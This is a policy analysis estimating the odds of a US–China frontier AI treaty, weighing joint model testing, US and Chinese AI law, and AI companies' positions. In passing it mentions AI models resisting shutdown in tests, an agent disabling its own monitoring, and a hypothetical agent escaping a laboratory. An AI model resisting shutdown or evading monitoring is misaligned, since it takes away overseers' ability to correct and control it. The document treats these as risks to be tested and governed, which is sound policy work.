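Western bodies already test Chinese models without Beijing's help, because many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes an assessment of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 by the security research firm Irregular. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the tests were not identical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also examined GLM-5.3 and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems in hacking.

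Chinese testers can't easily do the same with the strongest American models because companies keep them on their own servers. Fangcun's chief executive told Global Times that limited access to closed systems constrains independent researchers. Anthropic has also blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services. Chinese officials have questioned why Anthropic denies China access to Mythos for normal purposes, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

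The United States gains less from a joint test than China does, because it can already examine many Chinese models, while a test of a closed American model would give Chinese specialists access they don't have. Offering such a test would be a real concession by the United States, but China would give up very little by offering to test an open-weight model.

### Beijing's conditions and Washington's offer

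The most specific Chinese statement on joint testing appeared in a 30 August post by Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account belonging to the state broadcaster CCTV. The post was mostly an attack on Anthropic. Bloomberg notes that Beijing often uses the account to signal official thinking, so many observers read the post as China's terms for the September talks.

The post demanded that the two sides jointly distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. It also demanded proof that any rules would bind American companies equally, with the US investigating its own firms and requiring outside audits of them. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the post's proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

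The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, argues that Washington has mostly met the demand for equal rules. It points out that state officials are investigating OpenAI, that Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028, and that federal restrictions on new models have applied to American companies but not to Chinese open-weight models. This assessment seems too generous to Washington. One state's future audits are not a national rule, and the federal restrictions are secret, so Beijing can't check how they apply.

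Bloomberg understood the post to mean that substantive talks could start only after the US had provided proof, but He Lifeng met Bessent three weeks later even though the US had not provided it. Beijing's conditions were probably an opening position, or applied only to later talks on actual limits.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a smaller offer that Bessent made in November, to exchange "best practices" on testing. The two sides could do that by giving each other presentations, without running a test together or changing any rule. In May, Bessent had used the same phrase when he spoke of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and rolling them out to the world. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets that remark as an attempt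 to shape global rules.

The post and Bessent's remark each get 1½ points on the scoring sheet for statements because they are in writing and name an act. Neither should move the forecast from 14%. But the two governments have now raised the same subject independently, which makes some kind of exchange on testing more likely in 2027.

### What Chinese experts would accept

Chinese specialists mostly favour exchanges on testing, provided that Washington doesn't write the rules alone. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which collects views from May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports an exchange of evaluation methods and of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk-assessment or compliance systems that the US defines unilaterally.

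The dispute over Nvidia's chips suggests that Beijing would act on this principle. In the Fudan analysis, researchers at Cai's centre write that US testing of H200 chips bound for China has raised Chinese fears of tampering, and that accepting the testing could amount to recognising American authority over the supply chain. Beijing would probably object similarly if only an American laboratory could certify an AI model as safe.

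Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and prefers narrow steps such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and discussion of terms. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants China and the US to assess risks that cross borders, including loss of control over AI agents. Experts disagree more about who else should take part than Xiao and Sun disagree with Cai about testing. Cai warns against a closed club of technological powers, while an essay from CICIR, a Beijing foreign policy institute, argues that only China and the US can lead the world towards an effective framework.

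None of these views is official policy. According to an article from Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which leaves Washington to propose many of the topics. That makes it harder for forecasters to tell whether China is refusing or is unprepared.

### How much each step should count

Five possible steps would require increasing amounts of cooperation:

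- **Expert talks:** researchers outside government discuss risks and definitions. One such US–China dialogue has already produced three reports on AI terms, according to Tsinghua CISS.
- **Parallel tests:** each government's testers examine their own country's models for the same danger and tell the other side what they found.
- **Shared method:** both governments endorse one written procedure for a test.
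- **Joint test:** official testers from both countries run that procedure on a named model.
- **Mutual recognition:** each government accepts the other's test reports when deciding whether a company may release a model.

The table gives rough estimates for 2027, starting from 14%.

| Step | Chance if a treaty is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
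|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert talks | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 14% | 6% |
| Parallel tests | 36% | 30% | 1.2 | 16% | 13% |
| Shared method | 18% | 12% | 1.5 | 20% | 13% |
| Joint test | 10% | 5% | 2 | 25% | 13% |
| Mutual recognition | 3% | 1% | 3 | 33% | 14% |

Expert talks took place even while the official dialogue was suspended, so another round is no reason to update the forecast. A year without any talks would be a bad sign, because it would probably mean that one government had told its researchers not to take part.

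Forecasts should change only slightly if the two countries run parallel tests, because neither side has to give anything up. Brookings, which credits the approach to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, recommends it for that reason. Each country would adopt tests because they are useful at home, whatever the other did. Parallel tests are therefore easier to start than the reciprocal arrangement in the CCTV post, but they are also weaker evidence that the two sides are ready to bargain.

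A shared method is a better sign because officials would have to agree on what counts as dangerous. The estimates imply a chance of about 13% for 2027, above the automated forecast of 7% on Manifold's similar question, which predates the September talks and Bessent's remark about testing.

How much a joint test should raise the forecast depends on the model tested. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a ratio of 1.5 would be enough, and the forecast would rise to 20%. If the US government let Chinese officials test a closed American model, a ratio of 3 would be reasonable.

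Mutual recognition would be the strongest sign because each government would be relying on its rival's safety test results. But the motive could be purely commercial, such as sparing companies from testing each product twice. In that case, a ratio closer to 2 would be more appropriate.

These updates overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply them. A joint test almost always follows agreement on a method, so moving from 20% to 25% would be enough for both. The same applies if engineers from both countries also test a verification device that year, since one political decision could easily lead to both tests.

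### Could testing replace rules?

Governments may agree to test AI models to avoid regulating them. Trump opposes anything that would control the technology, but he also told the APEC summit that its "bad elements" needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Joint tests whose results triggered no restrictions would fit both positions.

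The network of institutes is some evidence for this objection. Its members are mostly friendly governments, yet after three exercises it has produced guidance for evaluators but no limits on models. Although it was never supposed to set limits, it shows that countries can test together for years without moving towards binding rules.

A ban on dangerous AI models would be nearly impossible to write without agreed tests. Scientists' 1958 work on detecting nuclear tests was similarly useful once political conditions improved. Testing probably makes a treaty easier to write without making governments much more eager for one.

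The best way to tell whether testing is a step toward regulation or a substitute for it is to check what the text says happens when a model fails a test. If the developer must delay release, the two countries are close to regulating AI development, and the forecast should rise by more than the table suggests. The forecast should not rise at all if the text describes testing as an alternative to regulation.

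### Could testing leak capabilities?

Testers try to get a model to perform at its best, so a good hacking test can reveal new attacks as well as produce a score. A rival can also use a model's answers to thousands of questions to help train a copy. The White House accuses Chinese companies of this practice, known as distillation. The Center for American Progress would therefore limit sharing to research on keeping models under control. It argues that better control is not a lasting competitive advantage and that everyone is safer if rivals have it too.

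Test questions can also leak. Developers could train a model on them, and it would then pass without being any safer. UK AISI reports that Canada's safety institute recommends that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on hacking or chemical weapons. Two rivals could follow this rule, but each would have to trust results from questions it hadn't seen. Confidential computing might eventually solve this problem, if it becomes secure enough to withstand a foreign intelligence agency.

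An easier start would be to test one open-weight model from each country for resistance to shutdown. Anyone can already download these models, and the test questions would give little help to an attacker. Testers could run versions with and without an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, since that instruction made a large difference in Fangcun's results. The two governments could agree to this test without settling their dispute over Mythos or chips. If they keep promising to cooperate on testing but haven't tried a test like this by the end of 2027, secrecy would not be a good reason for the delay.

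## US frontier AI law and whether it must come first

If American and Chinese testers found that a model was dangerous, the US government would need legal authority to delay its release. Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI law, so the rules for frontier AI come from a few states, an executive order and companies' own promises. A common argument is that a US law has to come before a treaty, because a government can't promise other countries that its companies will follow rules it has no power to impose. A weaker claim is that a law would make a treaty easier, and the opposite claim is that a law would take a treaty's place, because voters who felt safer would stop asking for one.

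These claims imply different updates depending on whether Congress passes a law. If a law is necessary for a treaty, passing one should raise the forecast a lot, and not having one by mid-2028 would almost rule out a treaty before 2030. If a law only helps, both changes should be small. If a law is a substitute for a treaty, passing one should lower the forecast.

### Negotiating abroad and at home

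In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the legislators, companies and voters whose approval they need at home. He called the range of deals that would win this approval the "win-set". Two governments can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose a treaty would cap the computation used in a single training run. The Senate would accept only caps above 5 × 10²⁶ operations, because American companies plan runs of about that size, and China would accept only caps of 2 × 10²⁶ or less. No cap would satisfy both, even if both presidents wanted a deal. But if a US law already limited runs to 10²⁶, senators would give up nothing by accepting the same limit in a treaty, and any cap between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ would be acceptable to both.

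Putnam also distinguished deliberate cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a government makes a promise and then can't get it approved at home. The US defected in this second way on the Kyoto Protocol, despite the warning in the Byrd–Hagel resolution. China therefore has reason to ask whether Trump could carry out an agreement he signed.

The number of votes he would need depends on the legal route. The table assumes that everyone votes, that every Democrat agrees, and that the parties hold the seats reported by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate.

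| Route | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | None |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | 218 in the House, 60 in the Senate to end debate | 4 senators |
| Treaty | 67 in the Senate | 11 senators |
| Domestic law over a president's veto | 290 in the House, 67 in the Senate | 31 representatives and 11 senators |

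The president could make an agreement fastest on his own authority, but it wouldn't give him new powers over American companies, so he would have to carry it out under existing laws. A 1961 law also bars the US from accepting a militarily significant limit on its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress, and this could apply to limits on military AI. Congress has approved arms control through legislation before, when it passed a joint resolution approving the 1972 interim agreement on US and Soviet missiles.

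The last row of the table counts against the view that a domestic law must come first. If Trump opposed the law, it would need as many Senate votes as a treaty. Some Republicans might even find a treaty easier to support, because it would also bind Chinese companies.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the speed and efficiency assumed in the earlier verification example, a training run of that size would use about 32,500 H200 chips for 90 days.

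| Law | In force from | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Disclose more about the largest models, undergo independent audits from January 2028 |

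California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger. The three laws mainly require companies to explain how they manage risks and to report failures, and none of them caps the size of a training run.

As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, California's SB 813 would have state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and developers who volunteered for certification would gain some protection from lawsuits. In July 2026, the main federal bill did not name SB 813 among the state statutes it targeted. An international agreement could use similar certifiers, but only if certification were compulsory.

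### The federal government's voluntary system

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order states that nothing in the section on these models authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

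The administration has not published the framework that puts this into practice. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, is suing for its release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

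*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Washington would have to change the framework before Chinese testers could examine a closed American model.

The system is less voluntary than its name suggests. In June, according to Biometric Update, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two models, and the company disabled both for everyone for 18 days because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". LawAI, which studies AI law, argues that the government has relied on improvised and possibly unlawful powers and that Congress should replace them with a statute. The June order is relevant to a treaty because it shows that an administration can take a model off the market when it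 wants to, though a court might not let it do so routinely.

The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is weaker. It calls for each company to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

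The December deadlines for auditors and minimum standards made the Accord more specific, but a company that missed them would break no law. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* quotes the Accord as saying that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". The first official hint of whether the administration agrees may come in early February 2027, when a report is due from the Super Intelligence Force, the group set up to coordinate federal AI policy (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

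### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. It places more duties on larger developers. The table draws on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Developer | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report serious incidents, publish a risk report with each new model |
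| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Register, follow a published risk plan, pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Give a government-licensed verifier access to unredacted records at any time |

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. These orders might be enough to stop a dangerous release, but a treaty that capped training would need a permanent limit that also covered runs posing no imminent risk.

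The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes "loss of control" of a model in its definition of a serious incident. That part of the definition has no exception for tests, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have counted as a serious incident. An international duty based on this definition could therefore cover failures in laboratories, as the working definition requires.

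The bill's test of acceptable risk, which weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, would be harder to use in a treaty. Washington and Beijing could agree on the risk and still disagree about the benefits, especially if one of them thought the model would help its rival.

None of the bill's nine sections deals with foreign governments. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a Future of Privacy Forum comparison, says the same two members' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, covered international standards.

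### The fight over state law

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including incident reporting and audits. Republicans have tried to limit state AI rules before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such rules from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a theory that federal rules already override some state AI laws.

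None of these measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Political pressure may have achieved more. In February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill, which later died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

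A federal law that removed state duties without replacing them would make a treaty harder to carry out. On 19 November, Trahan proposed instead that federal rules be a minimum and that stronger state laws survive. Her revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Losing him could matter more for a treaty than any change to the bill's text, because a treaty needs Republican votes.

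### After the midterms

The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both houses pass it first. Its supporters can reintroduce it in the next Congress, which seems more interested. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

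Other proposals go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal safety agency. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause before 2027. Trump would almost certainly veto such a bill, but hearings on it could show which Republicans might support limits if China accepted them too.

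The election should not change the 14% forecast much. Voters usually turn against the president's party in midterms, so forecasters in 2025 probably expected Democratic gains, though perhaps not such large ones. A Democratic Senate would be more likely to approve a treaty, but only the president can negotiate one. His successor will take office in January 2029, less than a year before the 2030 deadline.

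### Powers an agreement would use

| Duty in an agreement | Power needed at home | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the other country of incidents | Make developers report them | State laws only |
| Declare large training runs | Make developers register each run | No federal duty |
| Show that declarations are true | Inspect or audit developers | Illinois from 2028, voluntary elsewhere |
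| Delay a model that fails a test | License or suspend models | Improvised with export controls |
| Cap the size of training runs | Prohibit larger runs | None designed for this |

A president may be able to fill some of these gaps without Congress. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Critics doubted that the law gave him this authority. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before courts had settled the question. A president can therefore create a reporting duty within months, but the next president can revoke it immediately after taking office.

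The incident channel is the nearest practical test of whether US law must come first. Triolo told VOA that the channel needs domestic reporting duties first. If an agent escaped from a San Francisco laboratory and entered a Chinese university's network, California's law might give the developer 15 days to report it, and Bessent's officials might learn about it from the news.

Triolo is probably right about what the channel needs to work well, but it could open without a law. Companies could volunteer reports, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done after some incidents. If no warning came, though, Beijing couldn't tell whether nothing had happened or a company had kept quiet. A legal duty to report, with penalties, would make the second explanation less likely.

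### China's rules

China already regulates its AI developers more directly than the US federal government does. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on content, training data and security. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours.

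These rules leave out much of what a treaty on frontier AI would cover. The 2023 measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, and most of the American incidents of 2026 involved such models. The measures also set no computing threshold and don't require independent audits for loss of control. China's reporting rules would cover a break-in at a Chinese company, but perhaps not an agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a laboratory.

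China could close these gaps faster than the United States could, because the Communist Party controls the legislature and regulators can issue binding measures without a vote. Ministries and companies still bargain over policy, so Putnam's model applies in China too, but outsiders see much less of the bargaining. A public Chinese rule on frontier models in development would therefore be useful evidence, but without one, outsiders can infer little about what regulators have told companies privately.

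### Does the order matter?

The US doesn't need a law before it signs an agreement. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention before Congress passed the law that applied the treaty to private companies. An agreement limited to incident warnings could start with voluntary reports, and a president could use existing powers for some stronger duties. But the US probably couldn't reliably comply with a lasting cap on training without an act of Congress. So the claim that a US law must come first is mostly about whether an agreement would work, while the forecast covers only whether one will bind both countries.

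The evidence that a law would help is better than the evidence that it must come first. Companies that already report incidents would lose little if a treaty required the same reports, and Congress would have an agency ready to carry out the treaty. A law would also meet part of Beijing's demand that the US regulate its own companies first.

Whether a US law becomes a substitute for a treaty probably depends on how much it costs companies. A cheap transparency law could satisfy voters while giving companies no reason to want the same rules abroad. An expensive limit would put companies at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals and so give them a reason to want a treaty, just as the US aerosol ban gave CFC producers a reason to want one. But fear of that disadvantage could also prevent Congress from passing the limit. The Center for American Progress reports that Bessent rejected a pause in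 September, saying "the Chinese won't pause".

So the laws with the best chance of passing are the least likely to create demand for a treaty. If Congress wrote the Accord into law and did nothing else, a forecaster should leave the forecast at 14%. A law that capped training only if China accepted the same cap would be much stronger evidence, because Beijing would know exactly what it could get in return.

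### Signs to watch in 2027

| Event in 2027 | Chance if a treaty is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federal duty to report incidents becomes law | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 20% | 12% |
| Administration officials testify on treaty terms they would accept | 18% | 6% | 3 | 33% | 12% |
| A law forbids AI commitments to China | 1% | 3% | 0.33 | 5% | 14% |

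A reporting law would score high on the sheet for costly signals, but a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is enough, because voters are demanding AI rules for reasons unrelated to China, and Congress could pass the law even if the president had no interest in a treaty. To count, the law should cover failures in testing and require reports to a federal agency.

The signpost for hearings also needs a strict definition. The new Democratic chairs will probably invite many experts to discuss AI, and some will recommend a treaty, but that would be little reason to update a forecast. A hearing is informative when officials from the State Department or the Treasury explain which limits the administration would accept and how it would check China's compliance.

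Congress could ban commitments with one sentence in a spending bill. Since 2011 a clause called the Wolf Amendment has restricted NASA's use of federal money for direct cooperation with China, and Congress has renewed it repeatedly. A similar clause on AI could stop officials from negotiating or running the incident channel. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to pass such a clause, but it could survive late bargaining over a large bill that few members had read.

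A law requiring Congress to review any AI agreement with China would be harder to interpret. Congress passed a review law for Iran in May 2015, two months before negotiators concluded the nuclear deal, because members could see a deal was close. Sponsors of a similar AI bill in 2027 would have little reason to write it unless they expected an agreement soon, even though the bill might look hostile to diplomacy.

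## What frontier AI companies say and do about international rules

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower AI development, and President Trump refused. Support from the affected industry was one of the best signs of success among historical treaties. But most of these executives endorsed a general idea rather than a specific rule, which is a reason to raise the forecast less than the treaty record would suggest.

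### Why companies might lead governments, or only seem to

AI companies often learn about new dangers before governments do, because they run their models internally before release. They can also act without waiting for a law. If a company lets outside inspectors into its laboratories, negotiators have a working example to copy.

Companies' lobbying influences what politicians think is possible. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. As early as 2018, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. If the companies dropped this argument, politicians who oppose limits would find their position somewhat harder to defend.

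However, when a treaty is unlikely, a company may endorse one it doesn't want, because the expected cost of doing so is small. Suppose a treaty would cost a company $5 billion in profit, and endorsing it would raise the chance of a treaty from 2% to 3%. The expected cost is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, which may be less than the goodwill is worth. If negotiations were under way and the endorsement raised the chance from 40% to 50%, the expected cost would be $500 million. An endorsement is therefore stronger evidence that a company wants a treaty when a treaty is close.

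Responsible practices can earn a company goodwill among recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Companies may also be addressing investors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic published a warning about self-improving AI in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares to the public.

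Critics also suspect companies of wanting rules that keep out competitors. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already winning the race it proposed to slow. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* adds that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while the Americans were ahead. That is a good reason to distrust rules the companies write, but a weak reason to dismiss their support as a signpost, because a company that expects to gain from a treaty is likely to keep supporting it. DuPont, for example, backed limits on CFCs partly for profit.

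### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI made its most ambitious proposal first. In May 2023, three of its leaders suggested an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, and raised the possibility of capping how fast AI capability grows each year. By March 2025, OpenAI was asking the White House for relief from state AI laws, arguing in part that those laws would help China catch up.

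OpenAI has since moved back towards supporting regulation, mostly in the US. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's blueprint for a US federal framework, which includes evaluations of severe risks and outside audits. The review finds that the blueprint reads like a list of duties but depends on steps it doesn't spell out. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

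Two proposals from November could matter more for a treaty. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on common limits tied to how well researchers can understand and supervise their models, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI also published figures on how its models' perplexity has improved and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Two governments could write a perplexity figure into a limit, though they would first have to agree on which text to use for the measurement.

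Anthropic has been more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, without asking anyone to halt training. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

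The second essay, of 30 November, outlines a US law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its main provisions:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
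- Regulators would block models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Thresholds would track the danger more closely, but they would be harder to put in a treaty because inspectors would need an agreed test and access to each model. The essay proposes no values for the thresholds.

### The other developers and Nvidia

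Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI both endorsed pacing in September. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that he named no policy. His record is a reason for caution, since he signed a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause large training runs for six months and founded xAI the same year.

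Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted the call, according to The Brussels Times. TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg had published an essay in August urging the US to compete with China and prevent "government tyranny" over AI. Nvidia has reason to oppose any limit on training, because its customers would need fewer chips.

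Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, then sounded closer to Amodei. In an essay of 22 November, he wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI and that humanity would struggle to control unconstrained self-improvement (The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*). Twenty-two months earlier, as head of Scale AI, he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America "must win the AI war". His tone has changed strikingly, but Expansión notes that he didn't say what the industry should do differently.

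The most prominent Chinese replies to Amodei came from the government and state media rather than from developers. The foreign ministry called his essay fearmongering. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode that discussed whether China would also slow down, described Z.AI and Moonshot as still "turning the crank" in September. Chinese companies need state approval to offer models to the public, so they are unlikely to ask for limits before Beijing does, and a developer's request for limits would probably be evidence about official policy.

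### The staff letter and the Security Council

Employees had organised before most of their chief executives spoke. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies used a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to call on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. By 28 July the letter had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests some thought signing could hurt them.

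The letter asks for the ability to slow down later, so a government could agree without limiting anything now. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington start by using its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions and that governments would have to cooperate (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). Delangue asked for stronger standards on disclosing incidents but warned against decisions based on fear (FinanzNachrichten's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026).

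Amodei made the most specific requests. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. Mandatory incident reporting could meet the working definition of an agreement, but a ban on one use of AI would not.

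At the same meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the US would encourage AI, "not rein it in". China's ambassador called for stronger regulation, so the American companies sounded closer to China than to the US government on this point.

### Conditions attached to support

That closeness doesn't extend to chips. Amodei wants coordination with China while the US keeps its export controls. In January 2026 he compared selling China advanced chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026)). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs controls on chipmaking equipment and measures against copying American models.

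China would therefore have to accept both a slower race and its place behind the US. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will never agree to be permanently second. If he is right, Anthropic supports a treaty in principle, but on terms that make one unlikely. The condition might soften in negotiations, but a forecaster should give less weight to support that depends on something the other side has rejected.

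Amodei's other condition is verification, which his proposals would help to meet. Evaluators inside a laboratory could learn whether the company was following the limits it had accepted, but a treaty would need evaluators whom both governments trust.

### Pauses, evaluators and money

| Company | Slower development | Specific rule in its 2026 proposals | Recent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For | Legal waiting period, mandatory tests | Delayed a training run, admitted evaluators |
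| OpenAI | For | Audits and risk evaluations under US law | Promised to admit evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | For | None in its endorsement | Released four models in about five weeks |
| xAI | For | None in its endorsement | Raised $20 billion for expansion |
| Meta | Divided | None in Wang's essay | Delayed its Muse model by several months |

Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and suspended general releases of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", since the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released its four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show that not all of Anthropic's main rivals have followed its example, though they don't strictly contradict Hassabis, because pacing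 as Amodei defines it allows progress to continue.

The delay is still fairly weak evidence of commitment. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, Reuters reported, so investors evidently did not expect it to cost much. Anthropic also waits only 14 days before using its own new models to help build the next ones, less than a quarter of the minimum it wants in law. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, and Anthropic can end them whenever it likes. But he proposed the law 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it is hard to explain his campaign only as publicity for the share sale.

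Companies are often less favourable to regulation in their positions on particular bills than in their speeches. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models and a way to shut them down. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 a year later. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to thezvi's *AI #191*, it was similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker.

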